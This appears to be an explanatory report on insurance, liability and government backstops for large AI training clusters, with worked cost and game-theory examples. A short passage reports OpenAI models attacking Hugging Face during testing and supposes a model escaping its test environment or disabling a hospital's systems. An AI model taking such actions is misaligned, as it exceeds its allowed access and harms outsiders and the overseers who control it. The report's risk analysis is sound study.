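# Insurance and government backstops for catastrophic failure of large AI training infrastructure

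## What can fail, and who could be made to pay

Companies train and run large AI models on clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work as one system, along with their buildings, power and cooling. The biggest clusters now cost tens of billions of dollars each, more than insurers will usually cover at a single site. The models trained on them can also harm people who never had any dealings with the company in charge. That company, its insurers, its lenders, the victims or taxpayers may bear the cost of a serious failure, depending largely on the kind of loss. An arrangement that pays for a company's burnt chips may not compensate a stranger whose bank account the company's model emptied, especially if the stranger lives in another country.

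### What a cluster contains and what it costs

Most of the cost of a large AI data centre is computing hardware. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such sites through satellite images and permits, puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). One gigawatt would serve around a million American homes. Of the $44 billion, $30 billion buys computing hardware and $14 billion pays for the land, the building, construction work, and electrical and mechanical equipment. A separate Epoch AI model of a one-gigawatt site includes servers, the network that links them, a building with liquid cooling, substations that bring in power, and fibre cables that connect the site to outside networks.

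Stargate Abilene, in Texas, has eight buildings. Its developer, Crusoe (2025), announced that each would run its chips on a single network and cool them with liquid in a closed loop. The Decoder reports up to 50,000 Nvidia chips per building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the site had reached 824 megawatts and a capital cost of $31.2 billion by 1 November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the cost of Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, at $39.3 billion in October. These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time. Its cost figures rise and fall with the power figures.

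Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, and share a hardware owner or facility operator, even if no network connects them. A campus defined this way can hold several clusters and several customers. The difference between a campus and a cluster matters to insurers because a tornado damages buildings in one area, while a software fault can spread through a network.

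### Owners, operators, lenders and developers

At Abilene almost every role belongs to a different company. Crusoe sponsored the buildings jointly with two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. TechSpot reports that JPMorgan provided $9.6 billion in loans and that Oracle committed about $40 billion to Nvidia chips for the site. Oracle owns the chips and leases the site for 15 years, and OpenAI uses the computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the economist Tyler Cowen that his company does not operate its own data centres (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). The operator of a cluster is the company or public body that runs it. At Abilene two companies share that role, with Crusoe running the buildings and Oracle supplying the computing.

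In a fire there, the sponsors would lose buildings, Oracle would lose chips, JPMorgan would lose part of the security for its loans, and OpenAI would lose computing time.

Contracts can move a loss from the owner to someone else. Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* describes a trust that buys Nvidia chips and leases them to SpaceX for five years. The lease's "hell-or-high-water" terms require SpaceX to keep paying even if the chips break or become obsolete, which shifts that risk from the trust to SpaceX.

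Anthropic's $63 billion deal of October 2026 divides the risk further, as Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026) explains. A company set up for the deal will buy chips and network equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Banks are arranging the senior loans, which are repaid first, and funds of the investment firm Blackstone provide much of the junior debt. If Anthropic defaults and the senior lenders recover less than 72.5% of the amount still owed on the lease, Broadcom must pay them the difference. For example, if $100 were owed and the racks sold for $60, Broadcom would pay $12.50. Blackstone's funds have no such promise and would be repaid from whatever remains.

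Lenders often insist on insurance. *The big deal about data centers*, Blum and Lederer's analysis for Moody's, cites reports that investors including Blackstone passed on data centre debt in March 2026 because the projects had too little cover. Private credit funds generally accept less insurance than banks do, and they charge the borrower for the extra risk.

### Four kinds of loss

The most obvious loss is destroyed property. Operators like to place lithium batteries close to the AI chips to steady the power supply, and underwriters (who decide which risks an insurer accepts) worry that a battery fire would spread to the chips. Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market* describes this layout and reports that Iranian drone attacks damaged some of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

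The second kind is lost computing time and income. If a flood ruins a substation, the chips may survive but sit idle for months. Epoch AI puts the cost of owning and running a one-gigawatt site at about $8.5 billion a year, or roughly $23 million a day. Most of that is for the hardware and the building, so it continues while the chips are idle. The operator may also owe penalties to its customers. According to Blum and Lederer, these can reach millions of dollars for a few minutes of downtime at the largest sites.

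A cluster can also harm others in the country that hosts or backs it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. Hugging Face described "tens of thousands of automated actions" (cited in Fortune, 2026). A training run could cause the same kind of harm if a model practising with real software tools got out of its test environment. The operator's property insurance would pay nothing, because the building and its chips would be undamaged.

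Non-local harm occurs outside the jurisdiction that hosts or backs the cluster. Suppose a model trained in Texas disables the computers of a hospital in Kenya. An American legislature would decide whether any American backstop covers the patients, who neither pay taxes nor vote in the United States.

One event can cause several of these losses. The strikes in the Gulf destroyed property and permanently erased some customers' data. Those customers had a contract with Amazon that set out what they could claim. An outsider harmed by such an event would have to rely on a court or on somebody's willingness to help.

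### How a policy divides a loss

Suppose an operator insures a cluster worth $10 billion and pays a premium of $30 million a year. If the insurers expect claims to average $20 million a year, the other $10 million is the premium loading, which pays for their staff, capital and profit. The operator bears the first $100 million of any loss, called its retention. One insurer covers the layer from $100 million to $500 million, and a group of insurers covers a second layer, from $500 million to the limit of $2 billion.

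| Size of the loss | Operator pays | Insurer of the first layer pays | Insurers of the second layer pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 million | $60 million | nothing | nothing |
| $700 million | $100 million | $400 million | $200 million |
| $3 billion | $1.1 billion | $400 million | $1.5 billion |

Insurers buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance. If the second group has reinsured half of its layer, the group and the reinsurer each pay $100 million of the $700 million loss. An exclusion is a cause of loss that the policy does not cover. If the policy excludes war and an act of war caused the $700 million loss, the operator pays all of it.

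Data centre policies may cover lost income only after the first 12 or 24 hours of disruption, Hindustan Times reports, which amounts to a retention measured in time. Standard property cover leaves out slow problems such as heat stress and water scarcity, Blum and Lederer note, although cooling depends on both temperature and water. Some insurers have also started to exclude AI risks, according to Trout (2026) in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*.

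An operator may not want to insure its site for the full value. Insurers estimate a probable maximum loss, the largest loss they think plausible from one event, and for a campus of eight separate buildings this is usually well below the site's total value. Even so, the largest insurance bundles typically cover only up to $8.5 billion on projects worth up to $25 billion.

### Why insurers need independent losses

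An insurer that covers 100 sites, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 billion loss, pays out $1 billion a year on average. If the losses are independent, so that a fire at one site doesn't change the chance of a loss at the others, the insurer would owe more than $5 billion in only about one year in 1,900, and a modest reserve would keep it fairly safe.

Now suppose all 100 sites share one weakness and fail together or not at all. The average yearly loss is still $1 billion, but once in a century, on average, the insurer owes $100 billion. Insuring more sites with the same weakness only makes that loss larger. Economists call such losses correlated, and an insurer that covers them must either hold far more capital, which raises the premium, or limit how much coverage it sells.

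Real sites fall between these cases. Of the 99 data centres that Epoch AI covers, 15 are in Texas. A regional grid failure could stop several operators at once. About 40% of American data centre capacity is in zones often exposed to tornadoes, according to figures from the reinsurer Swiss Re reported in Hindustan Times. Insurers may find it even harder to spread the risk of harm from AI models, because all customers running copies of the same model are exposed to the same flaws.

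Even when losses are independent, insurers face moral hazard, the tendency to take less care because someone else bears the loss. An operator with full fire cover has less reason to pay to move its batteries away from its chips. A retention helps because the operator bears part of the loss itself.

Adverse selection arises when buyers know their own risk better than the insurer does. Suppose half of all operators expect losses of $10 million a year and the other half expect $30 million. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone $20 million. Many of the safer operators find this too expensive and drop their cover, so the average claim among those who stay rises and the insurer has to raise its price towards $30 million. The problem is worse when the insurer has little data on past losses. Blum and Lederer describe such data for large data centres as limited, and say insurers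 add an "uncertainty premium" because of it.

### Three forms of public backstop

A public backstop is a government's promise or practice of paying part of a loss. Its three forms differ in who receives the money and what must happen before the government pays.

Under a credit guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if a borrower defaults for any reason, whether a fire ruined it or customers lost interest in its product. Broadcom's promise to Anthropic's senior lenders is a private version of this. A guarantee makes loans cheaper but does not compensate anyone harmed by a model.

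Catastrophe cover is a promise made in advance to pay for specified losses from a specified kind of disaster, often those above the amount that private insurers cover. It can pay for losses to the operator's property, damages the operator owes to others, or both.

No contract requires the government to provide relief after the event. The government decides to pay once it has seen the damage, and it may help the victims, the operator or the operator's creditors. Expected relief is public money that a party counts on before the event, though nobody has promised it.

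Public debate confuses these forms partly because people use the same few words for all of them. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke in November 2025 of a government "backstop", meaning federal loan guarantees, and soon retracted the idea. Altman's interview with Cowen, in which he called the government the "insurer of last resort", came out the same day as Friar's remark, and Gizmodo remarked that an average listener might hear several executives asking for the same rescue.

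Altman, however, was answering a question about catastrophe cover. Cowen had asked whether the federal government would come to insure AI companies as, in his account, it insures nuclear plants. Altman cited financial crises, where the state had stepped in afterwards, and added, "I don't want them writing our insurance policies." In a later statement, summarised by CIOL, he accepted a role for the state in catastrophes such as a nation-scale cyberattack by AI, but said it should not pay for private construction.

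The forms also overlap in their effects. If an uninsured fire bankrupts an operator, a credit guarantee pays its lenders, much as catastrophe cover might have done.

"Uninsured public risk" is another phrase with two uses. It can mean a possible uninsured loss of public property, such as a cluster the state owns. The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* reports that Altman suggested governments might build and own AI infrastructure. If such a cluster burned down without insurance, taxpayers would bear the loss. The phrase can also mean an uninsured danger to the public, whoever owns the cluster. If a private company's model knocked out a power grid and the damages exceeded the company's assets, households and businesses would bear the rest unless the state compensated them.

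## When an operator should buy insurance and when it should bear the loss

Suppose that no government will pay anything, before or after a loss. An operator that owns its cluster can then pay an insurer a fixed sum every year, or it can keep a small chance of a very large loss. Let L be the size of the loss, p the chance of it in any one year and P the annual premium. The operator should buy when

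P < pL + b

Here pL is the expected loss, and b, the benefit of certainty, is the most the operator would pay each year, on top of the expected loss, to remove the risk. Since P minus pL is the premium loading, the rule is to buy when the loading is less than b. An operator with a b of zero would lose money on average with every policy it bought.

### Why certainty is worth money to a company

A large company has a less obvious reason to buy insurance than a family that would lose its home in a fire. The company's shareholders may each own small stakes in hundreds of others, so a fire at one cluster barely changes their wealth. Main (1982), in *Business Insurance and Large, Widely-Held Corporations*, found it puzzling that such companies buy insurance at all. Yet they buy a lot of it, and commercial policies brought in 45.8% of net premiums in 2013, according to Seigfreid's synopsis of *On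 the Corporate Demand for Insurance*.

*On the Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Mayers and Smith, 1982), which Seigfreid summarises, is the standard explanation of why companies buy insurance. Mayers and Smith trace the value of insurance to the costs that a loss causes a company beyond the loss itself. In a bankruptcy, for example, legal and court fees take money that would otherwise go to creditors and shareholders. These costs grow more slowly than company size, so they weigh more on small companies. Seigfreid gives the example of a firm with a large share of its assets in a single warehouse. An AI developer that owns one campus and little else is in much the same position.

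Debt adds to the cost of bearing a loss. Suppose a fire leaves a developer with assets worth $15 billion and debts of $20 billion. Rebuilding would cost $10 billion and add $13 billion to the company's value. If the shareholders paid for it, the company would be worth $28 billion, of which $20 billion would be owed to the lenders. The shareholders would be left with $8 billion, $2 billion less than they put in, so they would refuse to rebuild even though rebuilding would create $3 billion of value. An insurance payout avoids this problem because the shareholders don't have to provide the money, which is one reason lenders often insist on insurance.

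More debt doesn't always lead a company to buy more insurance, though. *Corporate Insurance with Safety Loadings* finds that a company with a low level of risky debt generally buys insurance even when the premium includes a loading, which is a charge above the expected loss. At high levels of risky debt, the choice depends on the size of the loading. A heavily indebted developer may therefore skip insurance unless its lenders insist. The paper reworks a 1989 model by Schnabel and Roumi, who argued that a company with risky debt buys insurance with a loading only if it owes enough.

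The cost of raising new money is probably the largest part of b for a fast-growing developer. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1992), in *Risk Management*, start from the observation that money from outside investors costs a company more than its own cash. Outsiders can't easily tell what a company is worth, and they take a share issue as a sign that managers think the shares are overpriced. Froot and colleagues report in a plainer account, *A Framework for Risk Management*, that share prices fall by about 3% on average when companies issue new shares. Borrowing is cheaper, but a company already deep in debt finds it hard to borrow more. Many companies invest less after a bad year. A 1988 study by Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, which Froot and colleagues cite, found that companies cut capital spending by roughly 35 cents for each dollar of lost cash flow.

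The worked example is an imaginary drug company, Omega, that wants to spend $200 million on research and can't raise outside money. Depending on exchange rates, its cash flow will be $100 million, $200 million or $300 million, each equally likely. Spending $200 million on research would bring in future income worth $290 million today, while spending $100 million would bring in only $160 million, so a $100 million shortfall costs Omega $130 million in future income. Suppose a contract takes $100 million from Omega when its cash flow is $300 million and pays it $100 million when its cash flow is $100 million. Omega gains $30 million in total over the three cases, so its b is the average gain of $10 million.

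A developer that needs all its cash for the next training run resembles Omega, but a technology company with $50 billion in the bank can pay for both the repairs and the training run. A developer would also have less need for the insurer's money if its cluster burned down during a slump in demand for AI, because it would have less reason to replace the cluster quickly.

Tax savings and insurers' services add smaller amounts to b. A company whose loss exceeds its recent profits may be unable to deduct all of it from taxable income, and insurance can prevent that. Insurers also handle claims more cheaply than most companies could. Mayers and Smith expected claims handling to matter most where claims are frequent, so it should add little to b for a loss that happens once in a thousand years.

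### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, a cluster worth $25 billion has a 0.1% chance per year of total destruction, and an insurer offers full cover for $35 million a year. The expected loss is $25 million a year, so the loading (the premium minus the expected loss) is $10 million. Actual insurance programs typically cover far less than $25 billion.

A developer with this one campus, large debts and a training run to pay for has a b of $12 million and would pay up to $37 million, so it buys insurance. A cash-rich technology company that owns an identical campus among many others has a b of only $2 million. It would pay up to $27 million, so it bears the risk itself.

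These decisions depend heavily on p, as the next table shows. The premium stays at $35 million throughout.

| Annual chance of loss | Expected loss | Most the developer would pay | Most the technology company would pay | Who buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | $12.5 million | $24.5 million | $14.5 million | neither |
| 0.09% | $22.5 million | $34.5 million | $24.5 million | neither |
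| 0.1% | $25 million | $37 million | $27 million | the developer |
| 0.14% | $35 million | $47 million | $37 million | both |
| 0.2% | $50 million | $62 million | $52 million | both |

The developer buys insurance if p is at least 0.092%, or about one loss in 1,090 years. The technology company buys it only if p is above 0.132%, or about one loss in 760 years. Companies have run clusters of this size for only a few years, so nobody could distinguish between these two rates using past losses.

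The table keeps b fixed, although b should rise and fall with p. A b of $12 million at a 0.1% chance implies that an uninsured loss would cost the developer another $12 billion in bankruptcy costs, abandoned projects and expensive new capital. If b varies with p, the two thresholds change only slightly, to 0.095% and 0.130%.

The premium would also change if the insurer revised its estimate of p. Suppose the operator and the insurer both come to believe that p is 0.2%, and the insurer keeps its loading at 40% of the expected loss. The premium rises to $70 million and the loading to $20 million. The developer's b doubles to $24 million and the technology company's to $4 million, so each makes the same decision as before. The decision can change when the operator and the insurer disagree about p.

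An operator may think its site is safer than the insurer does because it knows the site better, or because it is overconfident. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suspects that the most successful AI developers are those that most underestimate the risks, because caution would have slowed them down. His argument concerns harm to other people, but a developer that underestimates the danger of a rogue model may well also underestimate the danger of a battery fire, and so turn down insurance it ought to buy.

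Operators can also insure part of a loss. An operator that can pay for a $50 million repair out of cash gains almost nothing by insuring it, and would pay a loading on top of the expected loss. It does better to keep a large retention and spend its premium on the layers where a loss would stop it from investing or repaying its loans.

### When the public owns the cluster

If a state owns the cluster, taxpayers bear any uninsured loss. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved in 1970 that, under certain conditions, the cost of bearing such a risk, beyond the expected loss itself, shrinks towards zero as more taxpayers share it. When those conditions hold, the state should not pay an insurer's loading, which is the amount a premium adds to the expected loss.

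The proof depends on spreading a loss across many people, not on the state owning many projects whose good and bad outcomes cancel out. Arrow and Lind attribute the result to "the risk-spreading aspect of government investment" (quoted in Gardner, 1979, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*). For small risks, the cost of uncertainty to one person grows with the square of the amount at stake. If n people share a loss equally, each person's cost is proportional to 1/n², so the total across all n people is proportional to 1/n and falls towards zero as n grows.

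If the loss of the same $25 billion cluster were spread across 150 million taxpayers, it would cost each of them $167. Assuming each has an income of $50,000 and is moderately risk-averse (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), b is about $83,000 a year for the whole country. The loading is $10 million, so the state should bear the risk itself. In a country with 3 million such taxpayers, the same loss would cost each one $8,333, and b would be about $5 million a year. Spreading the risk works less well in a small country, but the $10 million loading would still exceed b.

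The theorem applies to the treasury, which can raise taxes or borrow to replace what burned. A public university with a fixed budget may be unable to do either. If the legislature won't pay for a new cluster, the university faces the same shortage of cash as Omega and has a similar reason to insure.

### When a national cluster breaks the theorem

*A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, by Foldes and Rees, lists the conditions the theorem requires. The government must receive all the gains from the project, pay all the costs and pass the net result on through taxes. Each person's share must become negligible as the population grows. The project's returns must also be statistically independent of what people would have earned without it. Foldes and Rees considered independence unrealistic for infrastructure and basic industries, whose returns rise and fall with national income.

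Whether a public cluster meets this condition depends on how the country uses it and on what destroys it. Lightning damage to a cluster that serves a few university laboratories would be independent of national income for most purposes. If a cluster runs payments, hospital records and tax collection, its failure could make the whole country poorer in the same year that the country has to pay to replace it. A war or the collapse of the power grid could destroy a cluster and reduce national income at the same time, even if the economy hardly depended on the cluster.

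Spreading the loss over more taxpayers can't remove this part of the cost, because they all become poorer at once. Suppose the cluster's destruction coincides with a 5% fall in every taxpayer's income. At the same level of risk aversion as before, losing a dollar hurts them about 11% more than in a normal year, which adds about $2.7 million to b however many taxpayers there are. A 20% fall adds about $14 million. The loading is $10 million, so it becomes worth paying once incomes fall by about 15%. Insurers exposed to the same disaster would charge more or might fail to pay, so the state would need insurers that do most of their business abroad. Insurance on the cluster would also cover only the cluster, not the rest of the fall in income.

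Governments have often ignored this limit. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* argues that a misreading of the theorem has helped the public sector grow in several Western countries, because officials treated risky projects as though their risk cost nothing. In *Comment*, Geddes judges that the wider dispute over whether taxpayers or private investors bear risk more cheaply has ended in a stalemate.

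Taxes complicate the matter further. Arrow and Lind assumed that the government distributes gains and losses as lump sums and never taxes the project's returns. The textbook chapter *The Arrow-Lind Theorem* describes this as a convenient assumption that turned out not to be harmless. If a state pays for a lost cluster by raising income tax, each person's share of the bill depends on their income, so the two are no longer independent. This can benefit taxpayers, because they pay more in the years when they can better afford it. But Foldes and Rees concluded that the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances once a model includes a realistic tax system.

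The condition that each person's share of the loss be small matters most for harm to the public. If a faulty model on a state cluster shut down a city's water supply, the city's residents would bear the damage unless the government compensated them. Arrow and Lind assumed full compensation but acknowledged that this was unrealistic. Without full compensation, a few thousand households could face ruin even if the state's own risk is small for each taxpayer.

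### Harm to others and the limits of an operator's assets

A cluster's owner has every reason to take the full loss into account when the loss is its own. Harm to strangers is different because a company can't pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. The person will treat that accident as a $30,000 loss because a court can't collect the rest. Economists call such a person judgment-proof.

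For harm to others, the rule for buying insurance therefore becomes P < py + b, where y, the assets the operator could lose, is smaller than the harm L. The insurer still has to charge for all the harm it covers. If Shavell's person bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for damage he would never have paid for himself. People who dislike risk may still want insurance if they own enough, but below a critical level of assets they buy none.

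A company with limited assets also has less reason to take care. In Shavell's model, the best level of care x for society minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. An uninsured company that is indifferent to risk instead minimises x + p(x)y, where y is the value of its assets. Because y is smaller than L, each reduction in the chance of an accident is worth less to the company than to society.

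Consider a developer with $20 billion of assets whose model could do $100 billion of damage. These figures, too, are invented.

| Annual safety spending | Chance of the accident | Expected harm to others | Safety spending plus expected harm | Safety spending plus what the developer expects to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.5% | $500 million | $500 million | $100 million |
| $50 million | 0.2% | $200 million | $250 million | $90 million |
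| $150 million | 0.05% | $50 million | $200 million | $160 million |

Society would do best if the developer spent $150 million on precautions, but the developer's own costs are lowest at $50 million. Spending only $50 million makes the accident four times as likely as it would be at $150 million. The developer also doesn't want to insure, because at that level of spending even a premium with no loading would be $200 million, while it expects to pay only $40 million in damages.

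Low assets also encourage companies to start activities they should avoid. If running the model earned this developer $150 million a year before these costs, it would go ahead, because it counts only $90 million of the $250 million cost to society. Shavell's example was an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

How much a developer spends on safety depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability a company pays whenever it causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. In the table's example, suppose courts regard $150 million of safety spending as enough. Under strict liability, a developer would spend that much only if its assets exceeded about $67 billion. Under negligence, the threshold falls to $50 billion, because spending the full amount frees the developer from liability.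 In Shavell's basic model, companies have no demand for insurance under negligence, although a company that fears courts will misjudge its care may still want some.

One theoretical effect works in the other direction. Victims can't later collect money that a company has spent on safety, so a company close to bankruptcy may find safety cheap. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, attributes this point to the economist T. Randolph Beard and agrees with Shavell that the effect matters little for rare disasters. With a 0.2% chance of an accident, the discount is a fifth of a cent on each dollar of safety spending.

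Whether an AI company is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm as much as on the size of the company. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for most accidents, but not for the worst ones that people worry about. If a parent company puts a risky cluster into a subsidiary with few other assets, victims may be able to collect only from the subsidiary.

### When compulsory cover helps

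A government can require a developer to buy $100 billion of liability cover. Whether this reduces accidents depends mainly on what the insurer can observe.

If the insurer can observe safety spending and sets the premium accordingly, the developer pays for the whole expected harm. Its total costs are then those in the table's fourth column, and it spends $150 million on safety. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives a smaller example. Someone with $100,000 of assets, who might cause $1 million of harm, saves $100 by cutting the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. With $500,000 of cover and a premium that reflects the risk, the same reduction saves $500.

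If the insurer can't observe safety spending, a developer that spends more on safety doesn't get a lower premium. A fully insured developer in the table would spend nothing on safety, and the accident would have a 0.5% chance each year, compared with 0.2% if the developer had no insurance. Under partial cover, paying the premium also slightly weakens the incentive to spend on safety, because it reduces the assets the developer stands to lose in an accident. If the insurer charges careful and careless developers the same price, the careful ones help pay for the others' accidents, so compulsory insurance subsidizes carelessness.

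Even then, the requirement could let victims collect $100 billion instead of $20 billion. It would also lead a developer that earned $150 million a year from the model to give the model up rather than pay a $500 million premium. But a premium can stop useful projects too, if a company would earn enough to justify the risk but can't raise the money in advance. Shavell concludes that the best compulsory amount of coverage may be well below the full harm.

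Shavell expected insurers to assess safety devices better than behaviour, since they can check that a nuclear plant has a safety system but may struggle to judge how well the company trains its staff. For a cluster, an inspector can confirm that a test environment has no internet connection. It's much harder to confirm that engineers never make exceptions under deadline pressure, or that a model will behave in use as it did in tests. A developer also changes its models far more often than a utility changes its reactors, so an inspection goes out of date sooner.

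A retention would restore some of the operator's incentive to take care, and insurers can refuse to cover developers that ignore safety rules. Trout believes these tools could make insurance useful against catastrophic AI accidents, particularly those that harm people who aren't customers. He cites studies of environmental damage which found that companies with limited assets took less care and that compulsory insurance improved results in oil and gas drilling. But insurers can learn from a long record of drilling accidents, and almost no such record exists for large AI accidents.

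A government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets instead of insurance. This keeps out the poorest companies without making the rest less careful, so Shavell finds that it may be the better policy when insurers can't observe care. But it also excludes some companies whose work would have been worth the risk. Shavell assumes that care affects the chance of an accident but not its size. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) makes the opposite assumption and finds that banning judgment-proof parties could be the best policy. AI developers can affect both the chance and the size of an accident. Testing a model before release makes an accident less likely, and a fast way to shut the model down limits the damage.

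## How the expectation of public relief changes the decision

The rule P < pL + b assumes that an operator without insurance bears the whole loss itself. A government might instead pay part of it. Let q be the chance that the state helps after an uninsured loss, and r the share of the loss it pays if it does. On average the state then bears a fraction qr of the loss, so the operator should buy insurance only when

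P < pL(1 − qr) + b

The indebted developer in the earlier example expected to lose $25 million a year on its $25 billion cluster and had a b of $12 million, so it bought full cover at $35 million. If it believes there is an even chance that the state would pay 60% of the loss (q = 0.5, r = 0.6), its expected loss falls to $17.5 million a year. The most it would pay for insurance then falls from $37 million to $29.5 million, which is less than the premium, so it stops buying.

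Economists call this charity hazard, the tendency to buy less insurance because one expects relief. This developer would decline insurance once qr passes 8%, so a 10% chance of the state paying 90% of the loss would be enough. If qr passes 48%, the developer would refuse even a policy with no loading.

The formula keeps b fixed, but relief probably lowers it too. If bankruptcy and the other knock-on costs shrink in proportion to the developer's share of the loss, b falls by 30% to $8.4 million. The developer would then pay at most $25.9 million, which leaves the insurer less than $1 million for its loading.

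### The Samaritan's dilemma

A government could try to prevent charity hazard by announcing that it will never rescue an operator, but this would work only if operators believed it. James Buchanan's 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, reprinted in the *Independent Review* in 2025, explains why people who count on help are often right to do so.

Buchanan imagined a giver who chooses whether to help and a beneficiary who chooses how hard to work. In *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, Sescon assigns each player payoffs from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each cell lists the giver's payoff first.

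| | Beneficiary works more | Beneficiary works less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giver helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Giver refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The giver prefers to help whatever the beneficiary does. The beneficiary knows this and works less, so the giver ends up with a payoff of 3 instead of 4. Moving first wouldn't help the giver, because refusing at the outset would make the beneficiary work more but leave her with 2.

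In Buchanan's other version, which he called passive, the giver helps only if the beneficiary works less. Sescon compares the giver to someone facing a ransom demand, because the giver's conscience won't let her leave people in dire need. This version is closer to disaster relief, since a government doesn't want to pay an operator whose insurer is already paying.

The decision can be modeled as a game between a developer and a state. The developer first decides whether to insure its cluster. If the cluster burns down uninsured, the state then decides whether to pay for a rescue. Suppose hospitals and banks depend on the cluster, so that leaving it in ruins would cost the country $20 billion, while a rescue would cost the state $15 billion. The state would have preferred an insured developer, which would have cost it nothing, but after the fire that is no longer possible, so it pays the $15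 billion to avoid the larger loss. The developer can work this out in advance, so it doesn't buy insurance.

If the state could bind itself to refuse relief before the developer decided whether to insure, the developer would insure and the state would never face the choice. But after a loss, the state has little reason to keep its promise. Refusing relief would hurt the country immediately, and the only benefit would be that other operators might take the next warning seriously. That benefit is small if such losses happen once in several decades, and much of it would go to a later government.

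*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that governments can't credibly commit to letting a critical economic sector fail or to leaving the victims of a major disaster without relief. On this view, a state carries the risk even if it has promised nothing. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* finds that more altruistic givers are less likely to show the firmness Buchanan recommended, which suggests that kinder governments have a harder time refusing relief.

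The argument depends on how much the country would lose if the state refused to pay. If other companies could take over the cluster's work within a day, that loss might be only $1 billion, and the state could easily refuse to pay $15 billion. The developer in the formula put q at 0.5 because it couldn't know beforehand how much damage the outage would do or who would be in office.

### Less insurance and less care

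Relief also affects how carefully people behave, even if they insure everything the state won't pay for. Kaplow (1989) showed this in *Incentives and Government Relief for Risk*, a working paper later published as a journal article in 1991. In the model, insurers charge exactly the expected loss. The government pays a fixed sum to anyone who suffers a loss, insured or not, and funds it with a tax that doesn't depend on behaviour.

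Kaplow first assumes that insurers can observe precautions. Without relief, people insure fully and choose the spending on precautions, x, that minimises x + p(x)L, which is also the best choice for society. With relief of R dollars, they insure only the remaining L − R, and their premium reflects only that part. They therefore minimise x + p(x)(L − R) and spend too little.

Suppose that moving the batteries away from the chips would cost the developer $6 million a year and cut the annual chance of losing the $25 billion cluster from 0.1% to 0.07%. This reduces the expected loss by $7.5 million a year, so it's worth doing. But if the state has promised to cover $10 billion, the developer insures only the other $15 billion. Moving the batteries then saves it only $4.5 million a year in premiums, so it leaves them where they are. The other $3 million of savings would have gone to taxpayers,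 who have no say in where the batteries go.

When insurers can't observe precautions, people do best to buy only partial cover, which keeps them careful. Kaplow shows that relief does harm here, even if it only fills the gap that insurance left open. Buying more cover makes accidents more likely, and with relief in place taxpayers bear part of that cost. Someone who would have insured 60% of a loss might respond to 40% relief by insuring another 30%, and end up with 70% covered in total and less reason to be careful. Kaplow also shows that insurance alone could reproduce whatever relief provides, so the best amount of relief in his model is zero.

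The relief in the developer's case discourages insurance more than Kaplow's does, because only uninsured operators can receive it. An operator that buys a policy gives up its chance of a rescue. If the state instead promised the developer $7.5 billion whether or not it was insured, covering the other $17.5 billion would cost $24.5 million a year at the same rate as before. Going without insurance would cost the developer $25.9 million if b fell to $8.4 million, so it would still buy a policy.

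### Relief to the operator, the victims or a public owner

The formula describes relief to the operator. Relief to its lenders can have much the same effect, because lenders that expect the state to repay them have less reason to insist that the operator buy insurance.

Relief to victims is different because it doesn't automatically reduce what the operator owes. The developer in the earlier example of harm to others had $20 billion of assets and a model that could do $100 billion of damage. Suppose the model does that damage and the state gives the victims $60 billion. If the victims keep their legal claims, or if the state takes over the claims and sues, the developer still owes $100 billion and loses all its assets. If the law instead subtracts the relief from the claims, the developer still owes $40 billion, twice what it can pay. In that case, relief would reduce the developer's loss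 only if it exceeded $80 billion.

A legal cap on claims has a much larger effect. If the government compensated the victims and limited the developer's liability to $5 billion, the developer's expected bill at a 0.2% chance of an accident would fall from $40 million to $10 million a year. The $50 million of safety spending that cut the chance of an accident from 0.5% to 0.2% would then reduce the expected bill by only $15 million, so the developer would do better to spend nothing on safety.

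Potential victims also decide how much insurance to buy, and a hospital that expects public money after a cyberattack may buy less cyber cover. Coate (1995), in *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy*, models a similar problem among poor people who might suffer a loss and rich people who care about them. In his model, if the government gives the poor money with no conditions, they may go without insurance and rely on private charity if the loss occurs. The government can avoid this inefficient outcome by giving them insurance instead of money.

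By the same logic, a government could buy poor households insurance against theft by AI systems, which would leave fewer uninsured losses for others to cover afterwards. Coate's argument doesn't support free insurance for an AI developer, because the recipients in his model are people the rich would want to help anyway, and the government can require a developer to pay for its own policy.

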